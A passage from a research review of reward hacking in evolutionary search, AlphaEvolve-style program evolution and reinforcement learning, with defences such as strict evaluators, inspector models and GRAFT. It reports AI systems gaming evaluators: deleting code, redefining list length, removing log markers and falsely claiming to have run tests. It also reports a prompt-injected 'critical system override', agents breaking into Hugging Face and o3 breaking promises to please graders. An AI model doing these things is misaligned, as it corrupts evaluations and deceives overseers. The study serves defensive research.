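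Forgetting is separate from exploitation, because random drift doesn't raise the reward. Drift could still weaken good behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models trained with evolution strategies are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. The evidence on forgetting makes this doubtful, although it comes from benchmarks of knowledge and common sense rather than ethical behaviour.

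The random walk may also weaken the population-average argument. If almost every direction is flat, small random changes to the parameters leave most of what a model has learned intact. Hoy and colleagues blended the evolution strategies model with the GRPO model and saw no sharp loss of accuracy at any proportion they tried. Learned exploits might be just as hard to disturb, and the noise would then remove few of them.

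### Longer tasks

None of these experiments compares how often the two methods produce coding agents that tamper with their tests. A long session gives GRPO more chances to sample a rare exploit. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 at each token, an exploit turns up in about 63 per cent of sessions of 10,000 tokens. Evolution strategies avoid this build-up when their copies of the model always choose the most likely token, so they might have a larger advantage on long tasks than on short answers. But if a capable model already prefers the exploit, as some agents in METR's tests seemed to, the copies would use it from the first step of training.

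Researchers have begun to train agents with evolution strategies. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) argues that these suit long tasks better than reinforcement learning does, because they link the result of a whole session to the parameters without dividing credit among its turns. It covers long reasoning problems, tool use and web browsing. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies evolution strategies to tool-using agents because computing gradients over long sessions takes too much memory, and notes that earlier studies mostly used single-turn tasks. On reasoning problems, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that evolution strategies cover a broader range of solutions than GRPO. Wider coverage could help a model find loopholes as well as honest solutions to hard problems.

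The comparison could use existing tools. Countdown is the standard task in this research, and the second check in Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code could be used to count cheating under either method. Few of their models learned to cheat under GRPO alone, so the comparison should include models that have already seen a few examples of cheating and should use far more than four runs.

Avoiding gradients is not enough to prevent exploits. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) left a model's parameters fixed and used an optimiser called GEPA to improve its written instructions. When the reward function had a loophole, the improved instructions described in plain language how to exploit it. Deleting those passages made the model behave better and kept its legitimate gains. An evolution strategy spreads what it learns over billions of small changes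 to the parameters, so an exploit would be much harder to find and remove.

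## What changes when a language model writes the variations

An evolution strategy makes random changes to a language model's parameters. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps the parameters fixed and has the model write new versions of a program. The rest of the evolutionary cycle stays the same. The older defences were developed for random mutations, which contain no information about the evaluator. A language model can read a description of the problem, can draw on extensive knowledge of how software fails, and may be able to read the evaluator's code, so it might find exploits much sooner. Unlike random mutation, it can also follow instructions about what the designer wants and check other candidates for exploits.

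### The AlphaEvolve loop

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot change (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). The system puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt with the problem statement. A language model rewrites part of the code, and the evaluator runs and scores the new version, which may then become a parent.

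Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, used a language model to evolve programs for 67 mathematical problems. Most of these programs search for an answer rather than print one. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds. One slow call to the language model can thus start a fast numerical search through millions of possibilities. The language model may come up with an exploit, or the numerical search may run into one without any understanding.

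Despite the exploits, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of the problems, matched them on 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

### Exploits that need no understanding

Many of the reported exploits resemble those that random mutation finds. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the project, describes one in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025). The task was to find a polygon in which each corner has four other corners equally far from it. The evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, which made the differences between distances too small for the evaluator to detect. Punch's search for carbon structures had done much the same with its atoms.

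In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Some early runs exploited the scoring by producing prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because a missing response counted as a success. GenProg's evaluator had the same flaw when it gave full marks for a missing target file.

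*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case. A language model stores information about each token of its prompt in a memory cache, and an eviction policy decides which entries to drop when space is short. The researchers evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. In a test that called for dropping 88 per cent of the cache, two policies scored 95.6 on a retrieval benchmark, against 95.7 for the full cache, but both had kept every entry.

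The original code arranged the entries so that the k most useful came last, then took the last k. The language model had deleted the short expression that took the last k, so the program returned the whole list, and the evaluator did not check the list's length. Once the researchers restored the expression, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0.

In a longer run, at iteration 1,264, the language model deleted the same expression from a function marked off limits by comments in the file. Only those comments protected the function, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention them and the software that applied the edits didn't enforce them. The edited program scored about 95.6 and replaced one from iteration 1,073 that had scored 90.7 without the exploit. The search then lost the earlier program.

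Random mutation could have done this too, since GenProg made most of its plausible patches by removing code. The language model in these runs was fairly small and wrote its edits without reasoning first. Nothing suggests it understood what the deletion would do to the score.

### Exploits that use knowledge

Other exploits are hard to imagine without a mutator that can program. One of the mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study said that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." A Python program can define its own kind of list and choose what number it gives as its length, so an evaluator that checks the length of such a list runs the candidate's code to get the answer. AlphaEvolve did this without changing the evaluation function. o3 exploited a similar weakness when it redefined the equality operator. An evaluator can prevent this kind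 of exploit by running the candidate in a separate process and accepting only plain numbers or text from it.

Evaluators that contain language models can be manipulated through the text they receive. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to question a cheap language model that had been given it. The programs came to phrase their questions so that the model's reply revealed the function. The researchers stopped this by limiting the model to "yes" or "no", but its answers were often wrong.

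In another experiment, programs questioned three guards in a logic puzzle to find a prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won every time, but it averaged only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed "prompt injection", slipping new instructions to another model. The final program told a guard that a "critical system override" required it to tell the truth, and won $110 every time. An exploit could outscore the correct strategy because the evaluator's errors kept that strategy from earning full marks.

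Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reported two further cases in 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer evolved faster routines for graphics processors. After the company announced large speed-ups, an outside reader tested the routines and found that some were cheating. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and then strengthened the evaluator.

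The other case involved the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests when it hadn't. Its developers tried to evolve this fault away by using markers in the agent's log to distinguish real tool use from invented. One version scored well by removing the markers, despite instructions not to. The developers could trace the change because the system recorded every version's ancestry.

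### Strengthening the evaluator

Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each number. Where uncertainty remains, the score should assume the worst. He and his colleagues did this for the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor of width 1. A program that checks the sofa only at separate moments would miss any collision with the wall between those moments. Their evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move.

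With this score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 per cent of the best possible area in the original problem. In a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. The researchers estimate the sofa's true volume at 1.84, so the cautious score understates it by less than 2 per cent. The time people spend designing such evaluators is a larger drawback.

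Sometimes correcting the final answer is enough. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) packed 26 circles into a square of side 1 to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Their evaluator allowed errors of up to a millionth, so they checked whether their record would still stand if every radius shrank by that much. This takes 0.000026 off the sum, which is less than their lead of about 0.00012 over AlphaEvolve's result. They also had to correct several mistakes in an evaluator that AlphaEvolve's developers had supplied for a different problem before using it.

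Poudel and colleagues now reject any policy that returns the wrong number of entries, however well it scores. This is a hard limit of the kind Deb used, and checking it takes almost no computation. They also advise naming the locked code in the prompt and having the software refuse edits to it.

Noise in the score can also lead a search to select lucky candidates, even when none of them exploits the score. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and each design's score depended partly on the random numbers used to start its training. If 2,500 equally good designs differed only by noise, the best would appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Training each design four times and averaging the results would halve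 that apparent advantage but take four times as much training.

The researchers averaged over several seeds and tracked measures that AlphaEvolve was not optimising. They believe much of the early improvement was luck. On held-out test sets, the final design had a weighted error of 2.53 per cent, down from 3.53 per cent for the type of probe the search started from. This gain was real, but smaller than the gain in the scores used for selection.

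### Using a second model as a critic

Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, and the mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments. Before a run, a critique agent checked the set-up against a list of exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had seen before. It caught common exploits and used few resources compared with a full run, which can take several days and thousands of calls to a language model. Exploits were still frequent. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Participants therefore tended to start a short run, watch it, change the evaluator and start again. Nobody compared experiments with and without the critique agent, and the researchers acknowledge that they have little evidence of its effect.

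*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) does make such a comparison. In its system, Vesper, a coding agent writes each new program. After the evaluator has scored the program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the score. Vesper bars programs flagged as exploits from becoming parents. The researchers tested each set-up twice on the circle-packing problem, giving every run the same budget of 40 million tokens. Some runs also let the agents consult a database of past attempts.

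| Model | Past attempts available | Programs per run, with and without inspection | Share flagged | Best valid score with inspection | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | No | 338 and 452 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Yes | 568 and 742 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | No | 101 and 110 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Yes | 87 and 90 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

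Without inspection, GPT-5.2 Codex produced scores above ten billion. These are impossible because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of the 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues removed all scores above 3 before comparing the best results. They conclude that inspection improved the search with the stronger model, but their figures show no gain once the impossible scores are removed. Inspection used tokens, which left GPT-5.2 Codex with about a quarter fewer programs. With only two runs per set-up, the small differences in the best scores could be due to chance.

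The exploits did surprisingly little damage to the runs without inspection. Vesper keeps five separate populations of at most five programs each, and 70 per cent of the time it picks a parent from the top fifth. In a full population that is one program, so an exploit with the highest score would be the parent 70 per cent of the time. The best valid programs may have appeared before the exploits took over, or in a population the exploits had not yet reached.

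A limit of 2.88 in the evaluator would have excluded the absurd scores with almost no extra work. Inspection is more useful against exploits with believable scores, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the flagged programs were of that kind. It also doesn't include a comparison of the inspector's decisions with human judgement.

The table below compares the main guards. Only Vesper's had a proper comparison with runs that lacked it.

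| Guard | Older practice | Main cost | Comparison without the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or worst-case scoring (Tao) | Repairing the simulator | Human effort, slightly low scores | Informal, before and after |
| Yes-or-no answers only (Georgiev and colleagues) | Limiting what candidates can reach | Less reliable answers | Informal, before and after |
| Missing response counts as failure (Kramár and colleagues) | Patching the score | Almost none | Informal, before and after |
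| Several seeds per candidate (Kramár and colleagues) | Repeated, varied trials | More training | None reported |
| Check on output length (Poudel and colleagues) | Hard limits | Almost none | Rescored two repaired programs |
| Critique before a run (Bäuerle and colleagues) | Watching and patching | Small | None |
| Inspection after scoring (Ishibashi and colleagues) | Inspecting what evolved | Up to a quarter fewer programs | Yes, two runs per set-up |

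### Does a knowledgeable mutator find exploits sooner?

Vesper's results suggest that a more capable model is more likely to write exploits. The inspector flagged 8 to 17 per cent of the stronger model's programs and none of the weaker model's. The weaker model wrote only about 376 programs under inspection, but if 1 per cent of them had been exploits, the chance of seeing none would have been only 2 per cent. Its true rate was therefore probably below 1 per cent, provided the inspector would have recognised the exploits. The comparison covers one task and two models, so it can't establish a general trend.

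GPT-5.2 Codex also reached impossible scores quickly, in runs of a few hundred programs, while Hillis's search used populations of 65,536 for thousands of generations. But these were different problems with different evaluators. A fair test would give a random mutator and a language model the same faulty evaluator and count how many candidates each needed to find the fault, which none of these studies did.

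### Does it help to tell the model what is wanted?

AlphaEvolve does use advice. Georgiev and colleagues asked it for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, and its first results were much worse than the best known. When they told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually came close to that size. Such advice can reduce exploitation indirectly, because better legitimate solutions are harder for an exploit to outscore.

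But selection still depends on the score. In a tiling problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a method that worked on square grids of every size, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 9 or 16. AlphaEvolve found methods that were optimal for perfect squares but unreliable for other sizes. Stating the wider goal did not make up for the narrow tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed its markers despite instructions not to, and many models cheated on *ImpossibleBench* even though Zhong and colleagues had told them to stop if the tests were wrong.

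Even if an instruction works well, a long search can undo much of its benefit. Suppose it reduces the chance that a new program is an exploit from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A search of 2,500 programs still has a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one exploit, and if that exploit scores highest, the algorithm will breed from it. Similarly, an inspector that misses one exploit in ten has a 99.5 per cent chance of missing at least one of 50, if its mistakes are independent. Instructions and inspection therefore work best with an evaluator that already excludes the easy exploits.

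Language models often explain their changes, which can make exploits easier to detect. AlphaEvolve's language model labelled its prompt injection as such before using it, so a search of the run's records for that phrase would have found it. The deleted expression in the memory-cache study came with no such label. Late in the probe search, the best programs contained comments that the researchers found hard to understand, about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which probably appeared because one prompt had asked for crazy ideas.

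### Training the mutator as well

In AlphaEvolve, an exploit exists only in the population of programs, so a designer who finds it can delete it along with its descendants. ThetaEvolve also trains the language model on the scores of the programs it writes, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. If a program earns its score through an exploit, this training makes the model more likely to write similar programs, even after the designer deletes the original.

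Wang, Su and colleagues rely on an evaluator that people must make "unhackable" by hand, plus a few automatic penalties. One penalises a program that copies another already in the database. Without this penalty, the model could earn a high reward by repeating the current best program, since most attempts to improve on it fail. The penalty resembles the archive in novelty search, but it applies only to programs that are identical apart from comments.

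Models trained this way progressed faster on the problem they had trained on and also improved on problems they had not seen. If useful search habits can transfer to new problems, a habit of exploiting evaluators might transfer too, but Wang, Su and colleagues did not test this.

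## Whether varied tests remove exploits or teach models to seek reward

If training can teach a language model a habit of exploiting evaluators, varied tests might strengthen that habit. Varying the tests makes any one exploit unreliable, but a model can still score well by working out what each new grader rewards, a general tendency called reward seeking. Researchers in evolutionary computation rarely had to consider this, because a sorting program or a robot controller can't reason about graders.

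### Exploiting a reward and seeking one

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people often confuse reward seeking with reward hacking. Reward seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and then doing it, whether or not that involves an exploit. A model can also reward hack without this reasoning.

| | The model reasons about reward | The model does not reason about reward |
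|---|---|---|
| It uses an exploit | It hard-codes the test answers because it concludes that this will score higher | A simulated boat spins in circles because this collects points |
| It does what the designers wanted | It leaves the tests alone because a grader would probably notice | It simply solves the problem |

A model that leaves the tests alone only because a grader might penalise tampering is hard to correct. It behaves well throughout training, but might not if it predicted that its work would go unchecked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual remedy for a bad shortcut is to add training tasks on which the shortcut fails. A model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards doesn't fail on the added tasks, so training has nothing to penalise.

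### Why more environments might favour reward seeking

The theory starts from an idea that evolutionary researchers would recognise. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of thinking spreads in training to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes in a population. For a language model, the equation can be written as

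Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs]

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is how many times as likely the answer is after an update as before it, and Δs is any change in the trait score of the same answer. The first term is selection and the second is called transmission. Suppose 10 per cent of answers contain reasoning about the grader, and an update makes these answers 1.18 times as likely and all others 0.98 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.018, so the share rises to 11.8 per cent.

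The researchers trained a model on school mathematics with GRPO for 20 steps and tracked features of its internal activations. They held each answer's trait scores fixed, which removed the transmission term, and the selection term then predicted the changes accurately. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common. The features had no labels, so the experiment supports the accounting but doesn't concern reward seeking in particular.

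In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits, including misaligned ones, become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they verified it empirically on different training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* proposes that reward seeking is more likely to emerge when models train in more varied environments, where an environment is a kind of task together with its evaluator.

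A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps. In each environment, a local trick starts in 1 per cent of answers and reward seeking in 0.01 per cent. Each step in that environment raises the odds of both by about 1 per cent relative to ordinary answers. Steps in other environments don't change the odds of the local trick, but they raise the odds of reward seeking by a fraction of that 1 per cent. This fraction is called the transfer.

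| Environments | Transfer | Answers using the local trick | Reward-seeking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | 98.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.8% | 68% |

With ten environments, each local trick gets only 100 steps and never becomes common, as a designer who varies the tests would hope. Reward seeking becomes dominant only if it transfers almost completely between environments. Varied training could therefore remove the old exploits while teaching the model to seek reward. How far it teaches reward seeking depends on how completely that behavior transfers, which the designer would have to measure.

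*Physics of RL* analyzes a more detailed toy model, trained until it stops improving. The model can succeed by reasoning about reward (reward seeking) or without doing so (the direct approach), and it improves faster at whichever it uses more. In a single environment, reward seeking can win if it works better at first and the direct approach is slow to catch up, or if it improves much faster. Adding environments speeds up learning of whatever transfers between them. Even if reward seeking is very rare at first, it wins with enough additional environments, and the number required follows roughly a power law. Simulations with dissimilar environments gave the same result, as long as reward seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

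The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't make a reward seeker any better at it, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. One commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic probably transfers well too, though it isn't reward seeking. By the same reasoning, varied training could favour careful reading of instructions, or any other good habit that works everywhere. The commenter also wanted the model to account for how hard each skill is to learn. If a reward seeker still has to know how to do each task, improving that knowledge directly may work better than teaching the model to seek reward. Another commenter suggested that motives specific to one context might make the best strategies there easier to find.

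Most of the evolutionary examples also lack the variety among graders that the theory is about. Jakobi varied the conditions of one task, and co-evolved tests usually vary the cases but keep the same kind of evaluator. A model trained this way could learn a fixed rule about that evaluator. Working out what a grader rewards becomes more useful when the graders differ, as they do when a laboratory trains one model on thousands of unrelated tasks.

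### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

Reward seeking is hard to measure because a reward seeker and a model that tries to help behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with the users' preferences. They trained two copies of the same model, each on about 9,200 invented documents such as news articles, company memos and style guides. The first copy's documents might describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behaved, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate the models in the documents.

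Both copies then wrote code. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers them) − logit R(grader prefers loops)

where logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Subtracting log-odds rather than percentages avoids understating the shift when a model already uses one style nearly all the time.

The researchers had tried simpler designs. Stating a preference in the prompt didn't work because a capable model may see it as a test. GPT-5.5 did, and chose the users' style over the grader's. Documents about only one party didn't work either. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, and adopted them because it reasoned that the leadership would support the law. Describing two parties with opposite preferences rules out the explanation that a model follows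 one party because it expects the other to agree. The researchers checked the final design on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained its capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over three coding habits and 14 evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

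Coding style is harmless, so another test involved honesty. The model had made a promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
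|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Switching from one set of documents to the other multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded completion. In the early version, both sets made broken promises much rarer than usual, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The difference in rates between the two sets is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

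### More training or more varied training?

This is good evidence that the late version of o3 acted on what it believed about its grader. It is weaker evidence about varied tests, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later versions from a single run. The later version had trained for longer, was more capable and had probably had more chances to learn which graders could be fooled. Any of these differences could have increased reward seeking, even if the variety of tasks had no effect.

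Another of their results suggests that exploits may be partly responsible for reward seeking. They tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. If successful exploits teach a model to think about its grader, varied tests that stop exploits from earning reward could reduce reward seeking. The net effect would depend on whether this reduction outweighs the advantage that variety gives to general strategies.

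In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The increase during training did not replicate. This doesn't refute the theory, because Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways besides the variety of their training tasks. But reinforcement learning on automatic rewards evidently doesn't always produce a measurable increase.

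Evidence from inside other models makes it less likely that o3 is unique. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. It found them even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training. When its researchers altered the activations to suppress the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward. The representation was therefore helping the model get reward, but this doesn't establish that varied tasks produced it.

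### When a learned exploit spreads

An exploit in an evolved program mostly wasted the experimenter's time. When GenProg produced a sorting program that returned an empty list, the researchers could delete the program and correct the tests, and the next repair started from scratch. A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so what it learns from exploiting a coding test can affect its behavior on other tasks.

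Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) is the main evidence that this happens. In its experiments, models that learned exploits went on to other misconduct, including sabotaging research. Højmark and colleagues suggest this is because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task properly. If so, even an exploit that looks trivial in one environment could do harm by teaching the model that the two goals differ.

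One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. Using the exploit then doesn't defy the developers, so rewarding it is less likely to teach the model defiance in general. According to Højmark and colleagues, this helps only partly and can still lead to unwanted behaviour.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a different remedy called GRAFT. As in many other methods, a monitor looks for exploits during training. GRAFT confines what the model learns from detected exploits to a separate set of parameters, which the trainers remove at the end. They don't penalise detected exploits, since that can teach a model to use exploits the monitor misses. In experiments, removing those parameters could prevent even exploits that the monitor was unable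 to detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. If GRAFT works on larger models, designers could remove a learned exploit almost as easily as an evolved one.

Meinke sees the attack on Hugging Face as an example of reward seeking outside training. Nobody had rewarded OpenAI's agents for breaking into that platform, so they weren't repeating an exploit that had worked before. METR investigated in August 2026 and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which fits Meinke's explanation well. But the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and a general habit of getting past barriers could also have led them to break into a new system. Even if they were seeking reward, we can't tell from the incident whether varied training made them do so.

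### Recognising a test without knowing what a grader is

A system can behave differently under test without any concept of a grader. Selection alone led Ofria's digital organisms to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs. Similarly, a language model whose training tasks share a recognisable format might learn to use exploits when it sees that format and behave differently elsewhere, without representing the grader.

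Language models also exploit rewards with no sign of reasoning about a grader. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four large models text versions of small grid games designed to test AI safety. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the scoring. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini collected points by stepping back and forth onto the same square instead of going round the track. In another game, a shortcut ran through a hazard. The visible score penalised the shortcut only when a supervisor was present, while a hidden score always penalised it. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one.

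A competent reward seeker that understood the supervisor's role would have avoided the shortcut under supervision. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make such exploits worse. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden scores widened. They attribute this to poor exploration, since the models started out good enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before they discovered a safer one.

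Models can also behave well by accident. In a game that tested whether a model would let itself be shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored highly on the hidden measure because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect. A safety test score therefore can't show whether a model shares the designer's aim, is trying to please a grader or has misunderstood the task.

Ofria's organisms show that test recognition alone is weak evidence of reward seeking, but simple recognition of a test poorly explains the behaviour of the late version of o3. Both copies of the model faced the same tasks in the same format and differed only in the documents they had read about the grader's preferences, yet their behaviour differed greatly. An organism that reacts to particular inputs would have behaved the same in both cases.

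### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could settle much of this by training copies of one open model for the same total number of steps, some in a single environment and others in ten or a hundred. Olmo 3 would be a reasonable starting point, since anyone can retrain it and it showed no rise in reward seeking after its original training. For each number of environments, half the copies would have evaluators with known loopholes and half would have evaluators without them.

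After training, the researchers would give every copy new tasks, some with the familiar signs of a test and some without. They would also give pairs of copies opposite documents about the grader, using the method of Højmark and colleagues. The two explanations predict different results.

| Change | If the model only recognises familiar tests | If the model seeks reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the familiar signs of a test | Exploits mostly stop | Exploits continue wherever the model expects a grader it can fool |
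| Reverse what the documents say about the grader | Behaviour stays about the same | Behaviour shifts towards the grader's new preference |
| Use more environments for the same number of steps | Exploits become less common and Δ stays near zero | Exploits of particular tests become less common but Δ grows |

A small model might never reason about its grader often enough for training to strengthen the habit. *Physics of RL* therefore suggests first fine-tuning the model on examples of such reasoning, then testing whether training on more environments strengthens the habit from fewer examples. Researchers could run the same test on a harmless general habit, such as checking arithmetic. If variety strengthened both habits equally, it would favour general habits of every kind, and the designer could try to instil the good ones first.

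The copies with sound evaluators would show whether varied tests themselves cause reward seeking. If Δ grew with the number of environments even when no exploits were available, closing loopholes would not be enough to prevent reward seeking. If Δ grew only where exploits had earned reward, the older practice of finding and repairing exploits would also guard against reward seeking, and designers could keep varying their tests.
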